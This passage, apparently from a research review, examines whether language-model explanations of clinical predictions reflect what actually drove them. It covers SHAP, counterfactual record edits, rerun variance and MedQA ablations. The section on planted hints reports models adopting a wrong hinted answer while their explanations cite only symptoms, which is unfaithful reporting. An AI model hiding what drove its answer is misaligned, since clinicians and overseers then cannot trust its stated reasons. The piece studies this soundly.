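| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

Half of the standalone explanations named none of the top three features. Picking three at random from the 16 patient characteristics in the study's baseline table would give an average overlap of about 0.12, which lies within the confidence intervals of both versions. This comparison is rough, because the mortality model may have used more features, but there is still little evidence that the language model could identify what had driven the predictions. Its high agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it appears, because it had been given the predicted probability.

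The agentic version used guidelines far more often and was slightly more plausible, but it overlapped less with SHAP. With 14 patients, the difference in overlap could be due to chance, but the likely explanation is that guidelines describe what should worry a doctor, while XGBoost learned whatever predicted death in its training data. Directing the explanation towards guidelines can therefore make it medically better without making it reflect the model more closely.

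The language model and the mortality model also received different data. Zhu and colleagues cleaned the values in the language model's prompts, for instance by removing arterial pressures below 20 mmHg, but left the mortality model's inputs unchanged. If one of the removed readings had raised the predicted risk, the language model could not have named it. Lactate was missing for 81.5% of the test patients, and XGBoost can learn from the fact that a value is missing. Doctors order some tests mainly when they are worried, so a missing result may lower the predicted risk, and an explanation based on the patient's illness would leave that out.

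### Supplying the correct drivers

An obvious remedy is to give the language model the SHAP values. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, also with an XGBoost model of death in intensive care. They had GPT-4o write clinical reports with and without the predicted risk and SHAP values, and a judge model scored the reports out of 100. With the most elaborate prompts, the reports averaged 88.6 without the extra information and 89.8 with it, so GPT-4o could write a highly rated report without information about what had driven the prediction. The largest gain, with a different set of prompts, was from 72.3 to 77.6. The researchers did not test whether the reports agreed with the SHAP values.

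Language models sometimes contradict the SHAP values in their prompts. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each prompt included the three most important features and the direction of their effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction correctly 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, a model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision.

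Many of these errors sounded reasonable. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with stability and commitment. Two models told some students that they had struggled in the past, even though these students had no failed classes and all their top features pointed towards passing. The models seem to have given negative reasons to match a negative result. A model explaining a high cancer risk could similarly present a reassuring scan as a cause for concern.

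Clinical data produce similar problems. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the SHAP values behind predictions of death from acute heart failure. Its explanations mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP contribution, but they gave the correct name, value and direction for only 72% of the features they should have covered. A smaller model sometimes wrote, contrary to the data, that a patient was receiving two heart drugs. The explanations also drew on clinical notes that the mortality model did not use, so a reader could mistake something in the notes for a cause of the score.

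Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had a judge model rate how faithful the explanations were. The explanations scored 0.76 on average, and a plain-text version of the SHAP values scored 0.75. A description with errors can't be more faithful to the SHAP values than the values themselves, so these ratings are a poor substitute for checking each feature.

When the drivers of a prediction are known, a program can check the explanation against them and have errors corrected. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations of predictions about diabetes, stroke and three non-medical subjects. About 30 misstated a feature's importance, direction or value. A language model extracted these details from each explanation, an ordinary program compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model revised any explanation that contained an error.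 With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell to 3. TrajOnco has no equivalent table, so nobody could use this method on its rationales.

### SHAP can be wrong too

He and Martens assume that SHAP describes the prediction model correctly, but it may not. To calculate a prediction "without" a feature, SHAP has to replace it with something, and there are several ways to do so. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions satisfies certain reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this holds only after one has chosen how to treat missing features, and different choices can give different contributions.

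Exact calculation can also take too long, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews shortcuts such as sampling some of the combinations and using methods designed for one type of model. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose shortcuts assume that features are independent. Medical features often depend on each other. For example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' data include both the lowest and the highest value of the same blood measurement, and varying the two independently can create a patient whose lowest value is above the highest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that small changes to a patient's data altered which features SHAP ranked at the top.

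More computing power would not remove every problem with Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which exact Shapley values give some importance to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and none to one that is relevant. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing such faults requires further assumptions, such as which features cause which.

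An explanation that disagrees with SHAP is therefore probably wrong about the model. If the two disagree about lactate, a researcher can change the lactate value, rerun the mortality model and see whether the predicted risk changes.

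## Changing the record to see what moves the risk score

TrajOnco has no table of contributions to compare with its rationales, but an experimenter can run it on a counterfactual record, a copy of a patient's record with only one fact changed. Three recent studies used such copies to measure what changes models' predictions about patients. None compared the measured effects with the reasons the models gave, so they can't show whether those reasons are faithful. They do show how much an effect can depend on the surrounding text, the prompt and chance, and any test of a rationale must account for all three.

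### Vital signs in intensive-care notes

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) made 166,731 edited versions of 1,001 notes on patients entering intensive care. In each version they changed one item, which was the patient's age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs. In one note, they changed a heart rate of 94 to 120. Eight models then predicted whether each patient would die and how long they would stay in intensive care.

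The researchers graded each vital sign by how far it was from normal, so they knew which edits made a patient sicker and should raise the predicted risk. They also repeated the experiment with short notes that contained only the demographic details and vital signs. The results for predicted death were:

| | Full notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk moved in the expected direction, average of eight models | 67.1% | 87.9% |
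| Prediction flipped, average of eight models | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Risk moved in the expected direction, GPT-4.1-mini | 62.9% | 88.3% |
| Prediction flipped, GPT-4.1-mini | 7.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini is also TrajOnco's default model. The same kind of edit flipped the model's prediction almost five times as often in a short note as in a full one. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note makes the vital signs matter less. An effect measured on one kind of record may not carry over to another. For example, a heart rate that decides the prediction in a ten-line note may hardly matter in a patient history of 16,000 tokens.

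Changing a patient's recorded gender or ethnicity flipped up to 23% of predictions, and a clinical rationale would probably not mention that influence. But the study has no rationales to check because its prompts requested only a label. If they had also requested a reason after each label, the study could have tested whether models cite heart rate more often when heart rate changes the prediction.

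### Irrelevant details in psychiatric profiles

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether facts that should make no difference change the risk score. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant features such as diagnosis and hours of sleep, and asked four models to score the risk of hospitalisation. Then they added irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time up to 50. They ran all 11 versions of each patient five times with each of four prompts on every model, which produced 44,000 scores.

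For each version, they averaged the five scores and took the absolute difference from the average for the original profile. To allow for the number of tests, they set the threshold for statistical significance at about 0.004. The rise in instability as irrelevant details accumulated passed that threshold in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that irrelevant details made the scores less stable across all models and prompts. On average, instability was highest when the prompt asked for formal, causal logic and lowest when it asked for expert clinical judgement.

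The first five details produced the largest jump in every model, but some of that jump is probably noise. An absolute difference can't be negative, so chance variation between runs makes it positive even if the added details do nothing. Suppose a model's scores for an unchanged profile vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two averages of five runs each will then differ by about 2.5 points on average:

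```
5 × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 2.5
```

The original profile's difference from itself is zero by definition, so all of this noise appears with the first batch of details. The noise doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini's scores kept drifting as more details were added, unless longer profiles also made the scores noisier. Comparing two sets of runs on the unchanged profile would show how much of the instability is noise.

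Unlike DeVisE, this study collected stated reasons. The models gave each feature a weight and a short rationale, and some of these were odd. They gave having a driver's licence +0.5 as a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence", and picking up litter −0.1 for healthy lifestyle choices. Liking vegetables got −0.2, similar to the weights of some clinically relevant features.

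Panda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether these weights matched the features' actual effects. A simple check would be to remove the licence, which should lower the score by 0.5 if its weight is accurate. The published comparisons can't isolate the licence's effect because the researchers added details in random batches of five. The odd rationales are therefore evidence of what the models write about irrelevant details, but the licence itself may have had no effect on the score.

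### Pregnancy risks compared with a calculator

Preeclampsia is a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can damage the organs. The Fetal Medicine Foundation's well-validated calculator estimates the risk from the woman's history and from measurements taken at 11 to 13 weeks. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026) used it as a standard for eight language models in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*. They described a low-risk pregnancy, varied one factor at a time to create 129 scenarios, and asked each model for the probability of preeclampsia requiring delivery before 37 weeks. They then estimated how strongly each of 22 predictors affected each model's answers and the calculator's.

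The fidelity score combines five measures of agreement with the calculator, and does not measure faithfulness. It ranged from 0.59 for Grok and Mistral to 0.81 for Claude. These scores make the agreement look better than it is. The published components reproduce them only if a model gets half credit for a correlation of zero and for getting half of the directions right. A model whose effects were unrelated to the calculator's would therefore score about 0.44.

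GPT-5.2 matched the direction of the calculator's effect for 20 of the 22 predictors, but Mistral matched only 11, the number expected by chance. Gemini gave almost no weight to mean arterial pressure, the calculator's strongest predictor. If Gemini attributed a high risk to high arterial pressure, the explanation would seem sensible to a doctor and fit the calculator, but it would conflict with the experiment's results. Cristofor and colleagues did not analyse the models' written explanations, so we don't know whether Gemini gives that reason.

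They also ran each scenario only once. A single unusual answer could therefore create, hide or reverse a small effect.

### How much the output changes without an edit

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical output, because tiny rounding differences can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Rerun variation, the amount by which the output changes when nobody has edited the input, can be large:

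- *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave models the same difficult hospital cases five times, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time.
- *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* ran 45 cases ten times each. GPT-3.5-turbo was right in some runs and wrong in others for 5 cases, and the newer o4-mini-high for 20.
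- Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran two small models five times on tasks that could involve ordering tests or drugs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and in every one of them the orders differed between runs.

The number of tasks with any difference can only grow as runs are added, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the share of pairs of runs that differed, which was 78% for the larger model at that temperature. The same measure applies to risk levels. If a worker upgrades a patient in 18 of 20 identical runs, the outcome differs in 36 of the 190 possible pairs, or 19%. An experimenter who ran the original record once and an edited copy once would get different risk levels about that often even if the edit had no effect.

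The model's risk level is probably least stable for borderline patients. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation from hardware and batch size hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Random sampling also makes the most difference when a patient's chance of an upgrade is near one half.

### A test for a single transition

An experiment on one transition would need to vary both the cited facts and the risk level inherited from the previous worker. Researchers have published tests of each.

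In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the case for survival and the case for death before predicting whether an intensive-care patient would die. For 1,000 patients, they compared deleting measurements cited in the rationale for the predicted outcome with deleting the same number at random. Random deletions hardly changed the predictions, while deleting cited measurements changed them more as the number of deletions grew. This is good evidence that the cited measurements mattered, but most measurements in a record are unremarkable, so random deletion was an easy comparison. Deleting equally abnormal measurements that the rationale had not cited would have been a harder test.

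Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, found weaker effects when models forecast whether clinical trials would finish. Deleting the passages one model had cited changed its predicted probability only 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages of similar length. For another model, the ratio was 1.2. In 37% of the trials, one model returned exactly the same probability after all its cited evidence was deleted.

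In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026), who were not involved in TrajOnco, asked models to estimate how likely an intensive-care patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current evidence fixed and changed the earlier estimate that the model inherited. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. When the model received its own earlier estimate instead of judging the patient afresh, its error grew in 46% of later assessments and shrank in 30%. A TrajOnco worker might likewise give a different level for the same evidence if it inherited "low" instead of "moderate".

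They also kept the earlier estimate fixed and edited the evidence. Strongly worsening evidence raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching improvements lowered it by 26. The difference remained after they adjusted for how far the estimate could move in each direction. Raising the estimate may therefore take less evidence than lowering it, so we can learn little about how a system lowers estimates by testing one increase.

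Combining these methods to test one transition, with repeated runs, is a proposal. An experimenter could try it on the invented patient's upgrade from moderate to high after her May 2025 scan. Suppose the 2025 part of her record also repeats that she smokes, and that the rationale is: "New 6 mm lung nodule in an active smoker." The experimenter would save everything the worker received, including the previous worker's summary and the memory, and run the worker 20 times on each of these versions:

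1. the full record
2. the record without the nodule, which the rationale cites
3. the record without the smoking entry, which it also cites
4. the record without an uncited entry of similar length, such as a physiotherapy visit
5. the full record with the inherited level changed from moderate to low

Each deletion has to cover the summary and the memory as well as the record. The effect of an edit is a difference between two proportions:

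```
effect = share of unedited runs that upgrade − share of edited runs that upgrade
```

For the version with the inherited level changed, the experimenter should count only runs that reach high, because a move from low to moderate is also an upgrade. With purely illustrative numbers, the results might be:

| Version | Runs that reach high | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 18 of 20 | | |
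| Without the nodule | 6 of 20 | 60 points | 30 to 77 |
| Without the smoking entry | 17 of 20 | 5 points | −17 to 27 |
| Without a physiotherapy visit | 18 of 20 | 0 points | −21 to 21 |
| Inherited level changed to low | 8 of 20 | 50 points | 21 to 70 |

The nodule clearly mattered, so this test supports that part of the rationale. The result for smoking is less certain, because the best estimate is a small effect but the interval includes an effect of 27 points. Narrowing the margin to about 10 points either way would take roughly 85 runs of each version of the record.

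The inherited level also affected the result, although the rationale doesn't give it as a reason. The effects of the nodule and the inherited level add up to 110 percentage points, more than the 90% of runs that reached high. This is possible because a result that depends on two things together can disappear when either one is missing.

Even the result for the nodule supports only part of the rationale, which describes the nodule as new. The worker might have raised the level just as readily for an old nodule. To test this, the experimenter could add a 2021 scan showing the same 6 mm nodule. If 18 of 20 runs still reached high, the nodule's being new would be a correct detail of the original record but would have played no part in the upgrade.

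Each run also produces a rationale, so the experimenter can count how often the worker cites each event. If the nodule had an effect of 60 points but only 5 of the 18 upgrades mentioned it, the one rationale a doctor reads would be a poor guide to the worker's behaviour. Repeating the test on many patients would show whether workers cite events with larger effects more often.

### When either of two events would be enough

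Deleting one event at a time can miss a cause completely. Suppose the patient also coughed up blood in July 2025, and either the blood or the nodule is enough for the worker to raise her level. Again with invented numbers:

| Version | Runs that reach high |
|---|---|
| Both events | 19 of 20 |
| Nodule deleted | 18 of 20 |
| Blood deleted | 18 of 20 |
| Both deleted | 3 of 20 |

Deleting either event alone changes the risk score by only 5 points, but deleting both changes it by 80. An experimenter who tested only single deletions would wrongly conclude that neither event mattered and that a rationale citing the nodule was unfaithful.

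Averaging over the order in which the events are added, as SHAP does, gives a fairer result. Adding the nodule to a record with neither event raises the proportion from 15% to 90%, and adding it to a record that already contains the blood raises it from 90% to 95%. The average of these 75-point and 5-point rises is 40 points. The blood also gets 40 points, so the two events together account for the full 80-point rise.

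This matters for cancer risk because warning signs often come together. A heavy smoker may have a cough, COPD and several suspicious scans, any of which might justify a high level. Testing every pair among ten events takes 45 versions of the record, or 900 runs at 20 each, and would still miss an upgrade that any one of three events could produce. Deleting every warning sign except the cited one takes fewer runs. Shen uses a version of this for clinical trials, keeping only the cited passages and measuring how far the prediction moves. If the worker still raises the level when the nodule is the only warning sign left, the nodule was enough to prompt the upgrade, even though deleting it alone changed little.

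### Unrealistic records and leftover traces

An edited record may describe a patient who could not exist. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues drew replacement values evenly from each range, and their "very low" range for oxygen saturation runs from 1% to 91%. About two thirds of such values are 60% or lower, which would be extraordinary even in intensive care. They acknowledge that extreme ranges can produce rare values. They also found that the edited notes were less predictable to the models, and that predictability fell further as the edits became more severe. A model may therefore be responding partly to how unusual the note is.

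Changing one factor while holding the rest constant can also create contradictions. Taken literally, the preeclampsia study's template would include the date a woman's last pregnancy ended, perhaps at full term, even if she had never given birth. The proposed test could create a similar contradiction in the worker's record if it removed the nodule but left an order for a follow-up scan of it.

One safeguard is to have a person or another model check each edited record. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses this safeguard in a system that matches patients to clinical trials. One model makes the smallest edits that would remove the stated reasons for rejecting a patient. A second model checks that the edits are complete, that unrelated facts are unchanged, that no new obstacle has appeared and that the chart still makes clinical sense. The matching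 system runs again only after these checks. The second model can catch faulty edits, but it may overlook the same things as the first, so a clinician should also check a sample.

Replacing the nodule with "lungs clear" would make the record more coherent than deleting it, but it would also add reassuring evidence, which could itself lower the risk level. Running the model on both versions would separate this effect from that of removing the nodule.

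Deleting a fact from the record can also leave traces of it. Nicotine patches would still hint at smoking, and a referral to a lung clinic and an order for a repeat scan could hint at the nodule. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed concepts from medical exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, and they similarly caution that removing a concept may leave the model's own knowledge of it intact. A small effect could therefore mean that the nodule didn't matter or that the worker inferred it from what remained.

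The new rationales can help distinguish these possibilities. Jang and colleagues deleted half of the cited evidence and had their model write its rationale again. A judge model then rated whether each original sentence still appeared in the new rationale, from 1 (still there) to 5 (absent). Sentences whose evidence had been deleted averaged 4.63 and the others 1.86, so most of the deletions had worked. If the worker in the proposed test still wrote about a lung nodule after the deletion, the experimenter would know that traces of it remained in the record.

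The remedy is to delete the referral and the repeat-scan order along with the scan result that reports the nodule. The control deletion must then be larger too, perhaps three linked physiotherapy entries of the same total length. A large change in the risk score would show that this group of entries mattered, but not how much of the change came from the scan result itself.

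## Removing cited reasons and adding hints in medical exam questions

A medical exam question describes a patient in a paragraph and has an answer key, so an experimenter can easily remove one fact, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have done this with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They compare the facts a model cites with the facts that change its answer. Nobody has published this comparison for TrajOnco.

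### Deleting the evidence that a model quotes

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 MedQA questions. It is the only intervention study that Jiang and colleagues found in the clinical literature. Each model had to answer in up to five steps, with a reason and an exact quotation from the question in each step. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

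One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. A model quoted each of these three findings in a separate step, so the experimenters made three edited versions of the question. They used four measures:

- Causal density is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- The damage rate is the share of removals that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first answered correctly.
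- The rescue rate is the share of removals that make the answer right, among questions the model first answered wrongly.
- Net flip is the damage rate minus the rescue rate.

For N questions, where question i has Tᵢ steps, causal density is

```
(1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [answer to i without quotation t ≠ first answer to i]
```

where the square bracket equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The results were:

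| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Net flip, in points | −28 | −4 | −16 |

Only about one removal in ten changed the answer, and the rescue rate was higher than the damage rate for every model. The published net flips differ slightly from the difference between the published rates.

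Removing a step did more harm than good for all three models, which is why their accuracy fell. Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite from the negative net flips, and their conclusion would suggest that many of the stated reasons were unfaithful. But the rescue and damage rates have very different denominators. ChatGPT's rescue rate is based on the 8 questions it first answered wrongly, and its damage rate on the other 92. A 31% rescue rate on 8 questions is about 2.5 questions, and a 5% damage rate on 92 is about 4.6. The same calculation gives 2.0 rescued and 9.5 damaged for Claude, and 2.4 and 8.0 for Gemini.

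Rerun variation could also produce a high rescue rate, and the study reports no reruns of the unedited questions. Suppose that ChatGPT always gets 87 of the questions right, always gets 3 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 10. On a typical first run it gets 92 right and 8 wrong, and 5 of those 8 are questions it could just as easily have got right. If the experimenters simply asked everything again, they would find:

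```
rescue rate = 2.5 / 8  = 31%
damage rate = 2.5 / 92 = 2.7%
```

The rescue rate matches the published one even though nothing has been removed. A model is more likely to be unsure about questions it answers wrongly, so its answers to them are more likely to change for any reason.

The causal density can also miss evidence that mattered when the case repeats it. For example, redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" from the boy's case leaves the next sentence, which mentions that he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals give only a lower bound and that the word "REDACTED" could itself affect the answer. They recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder.

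### Removing evidence is different from removing reasoning

The published prompts show that this experiment removes text from the question, after which the model writes new reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both describe it instead as removing steps from the model's reasoning. The experiment tests whether the answer depends on the evidence that the reasoning quotes. It can't distinguish a model that worked through its steps to a diagnosis from one that recognised the syndrome immediately from the silver hair and then wrote steps that didn't affect its answer. Removing the silver hair could change the answer in both cases.

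Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the written reasoning of 14 models, most of them small, on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped two steps, and had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The question remained visible, so a model could have solved it again, and accuracy can stay stable when some answers become right and others become wrong. But for the nine standard openly available models, asking for reasoning didn't improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone, so the written steps seem to have contributed little.

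In another test, the researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness. In 72.9% of these cases, the openly available models neither mentioned the new detail nor changed their answer. Keeping the answer was often reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning about the wrong illness is harder to excuse. Llama 3.1 kept writing about acute mountain sickness after a question about preventing it was changed to one about chronic mountain sickness.

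Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. A TrajOnco rationale is decorative for the level it accompanies, because the worker writes the level first. It can still be faithful if it names the facts that raised the level. Removing evidence from the record is therefore the more relevant test here, though it is less informative about whether written reasoning helps a model to think.

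### Answer position and planted hints

Afolabi and colleagues also tried to influence the models with two kinds of cue unrelated to the patient. First, they put three worked examples before each question, all with the correct answer in position B. If the models had picked up the pattern, they should have chosen B more often, but they chose it in only 1% or 2% of the questions whose correct answer was elsewhere. No explanation mentioned position, but the cue had no effect, so there was little reason to mention it.

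Gemini may be an exception. It was right on 97% of questions when the correct answer was not B, but on only 80% when it was B, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Afolabi and colleagues treat the influence of position as minimal, but Gemini might have avoided B after seeing three Bs in a row. If so, its explanations left out an influence that pushed it away from B. The experiment was designed to detect a push toward B.

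The second cue was blunt. After the options, the prompt added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." The model then wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, followed by its answer. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
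| Acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

These changes are far too large to be explained by variation between reruns. A program counted acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint". The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the program could have missed subtle acknowledgements and was designed to exclude explanations that mentioned the hint only to reject it. Afolabi and colleagues found no errors in the sample they checked by hand.

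Claude followed the wrong hint about as often when it acknowledged the hint (41 of 51 times) as when it didn't (39 of 49). Acknowledging the hint therefore didn't improve the answers, though it would at least help a reader see where an answer may have come from. When the hint was correct, none of the three models ever acknowledged it, even in the 34 cases where a model's answer differed from the one it had given without a hint.

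Following the hint may be reasonable, since the prompt labeled the answer as correct and a student given the same note by an examiner would probably use it. But when the answer came from the hint, an explanation that justifies it by the patient's symptoms leaves out the main cause. This omission is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the ablation results, because the experimenters knew what they had added and its effect was unmistakable.

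### What five physicians and ten laypeople rated

Afolabi and colleagues then asked people to rate the models' writing. They took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask medical questions, and had each model write one short reply to each post. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, include:

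| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Potential harm, lower is better (physicians) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

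The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, but the laypeople trusted all three almost equally. Claude's replies were limited to 300 tokens, which may have made them less complete. The physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of ratings for any model.

Across the 30 posts, laypeople's trust in Gemini's replies rose with the physicians' ratings of accuracy (a correlation of 0.47), but trust and accuracy were almost unrelated for ChatGPT (0.03) and Claude (0.12). Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (−0.37). These correlations are only suggestive. The paper reports 45 of them, and eight passed the usual threshold for significance, when about two would be expected to pass by chance. The raters also agreed only moderately, at 0.49 for the physicians' averaged scores and 0.50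 for the laypeople's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The paper describes the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they can measure only quality and plausibility. The physicians also rated replies to forum posts, not the explanations from the exam experiments, so we don't know whether they would have found the explanations that concealed a hint less convincing than the others.

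### Do correct answers have worse reasons?

In the larger study by Bolla and colleagues, six models answered 150 MedQA questions and cited clinical concepts as reasons for each answer. The experimenters then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their "causal faithfulness score" is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer, which is almost the same as causal density. They report that 23.3% of the cited concepts were causally necessary, although the scores in their tables average about 25%.

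The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language. The score was also lower when a model gave the same answer to a question every time, so they conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of good reasoning.

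Variation between runs would produce both patterns, because a model more often answers wrongly and inconsistently when it is unsure. Bolla and colleagues have the data to estimate the size of this effect, because they asked each original question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how consistent the answers were.

Let a be the share of runs that give a model's most common answer to a question. The chance that two runs on the same question disagree must lie between 1 − a and 1 − a², and 1 − a² is never more than 2(1 − a). If consistency is the average of a over all the questions, we can therefore estimate how often a model's answer would change if the experimenters merely asked again:

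| Model | Answer consistency | Change expected from a rerun | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax | 0.91 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.33 |
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.23 |

OpenBioLLM's score of 0.28 is about what we would expect if removing concepts had no effect. GLM-4.7's and MiniMax's scores are also within the range expected from reruns alone. MedGemma, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini scored well above their ranges, so removing the cited concepts probably affected these three models. Ranking all six models by the published score would be misleading, because OpenBioLLM would appear more faithful than MedGemma when it may only be less stable.

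This estimate assumes that the ablation runs used the same temperature as the ten repeated runs, which the paper doesn't specify. At a lower temperature, answers would vary less between reruns, and more of each score would be a real effect. The paper reports no control in which the experimenters reran the unedited question and subtracted the resulting changes. The published data therefore can't show how much of each score is a real effect, or how much of the gap between correct and incorrect answers would remain after such a correction.

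In one of the paper's worked examples, GPT-4o mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and the experimenters counted "DiGeorge syndrome" among the cited concepts whose removal changed the answer. But the syndrome does not appear in the printed summary of the case, so it is unclear what they removed. The model also gave a different answer to one of three paraphrases that kept the clinical details the same, which suggests that its answer was unstable to begin with.

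Correct answers may also score low because exam writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis. A model that uses all of them will tend to be right and to keep its answer when one is removed, so a faithful explanation can score zero.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation of their reasons. However, the overlap between repeated runs of a single model was about as low, between 3% and 13%. Some of the low overlap must come from different wording for the same concept, but the reasons a doctor reads may still depend on which run produced them.

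*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning varied across repeated runs of the same prompt, a control that both medical studies lack. The study then removed one news article at a time from the material the model used to forecast events, and checked whether the reasoning changed by more than that normal variation. In 23% of the removals that shifted the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, it did not. The same design would work for medical questions.

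### Comparing every concept's effect with how often the model cites it

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asks each version of a question 50 times to account for variation in a model's answers between runs. It also tests concepts that the model doesn't cite, so it can find both cited reasons that had no effect and influences that the explanations omit.

GPT-4o first lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment. It then rewrites the question once for each concept, removing that information while keeping the rest coherent. This should produce more natural text than inserting "REDACTED". The model under test answers the original and every edited version. GPT-4o then labels each of the tested model's explanations with the concepts it implies influenced the answer.

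The effect of a concept is the distance between the answers with and without it. Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

```
effect = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over the answer options y
```

Q(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P(y) is its probability after the edit. If removing a fact doesn't change the probabilities, the effect is 0. If it changes the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the effect is 0.51. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

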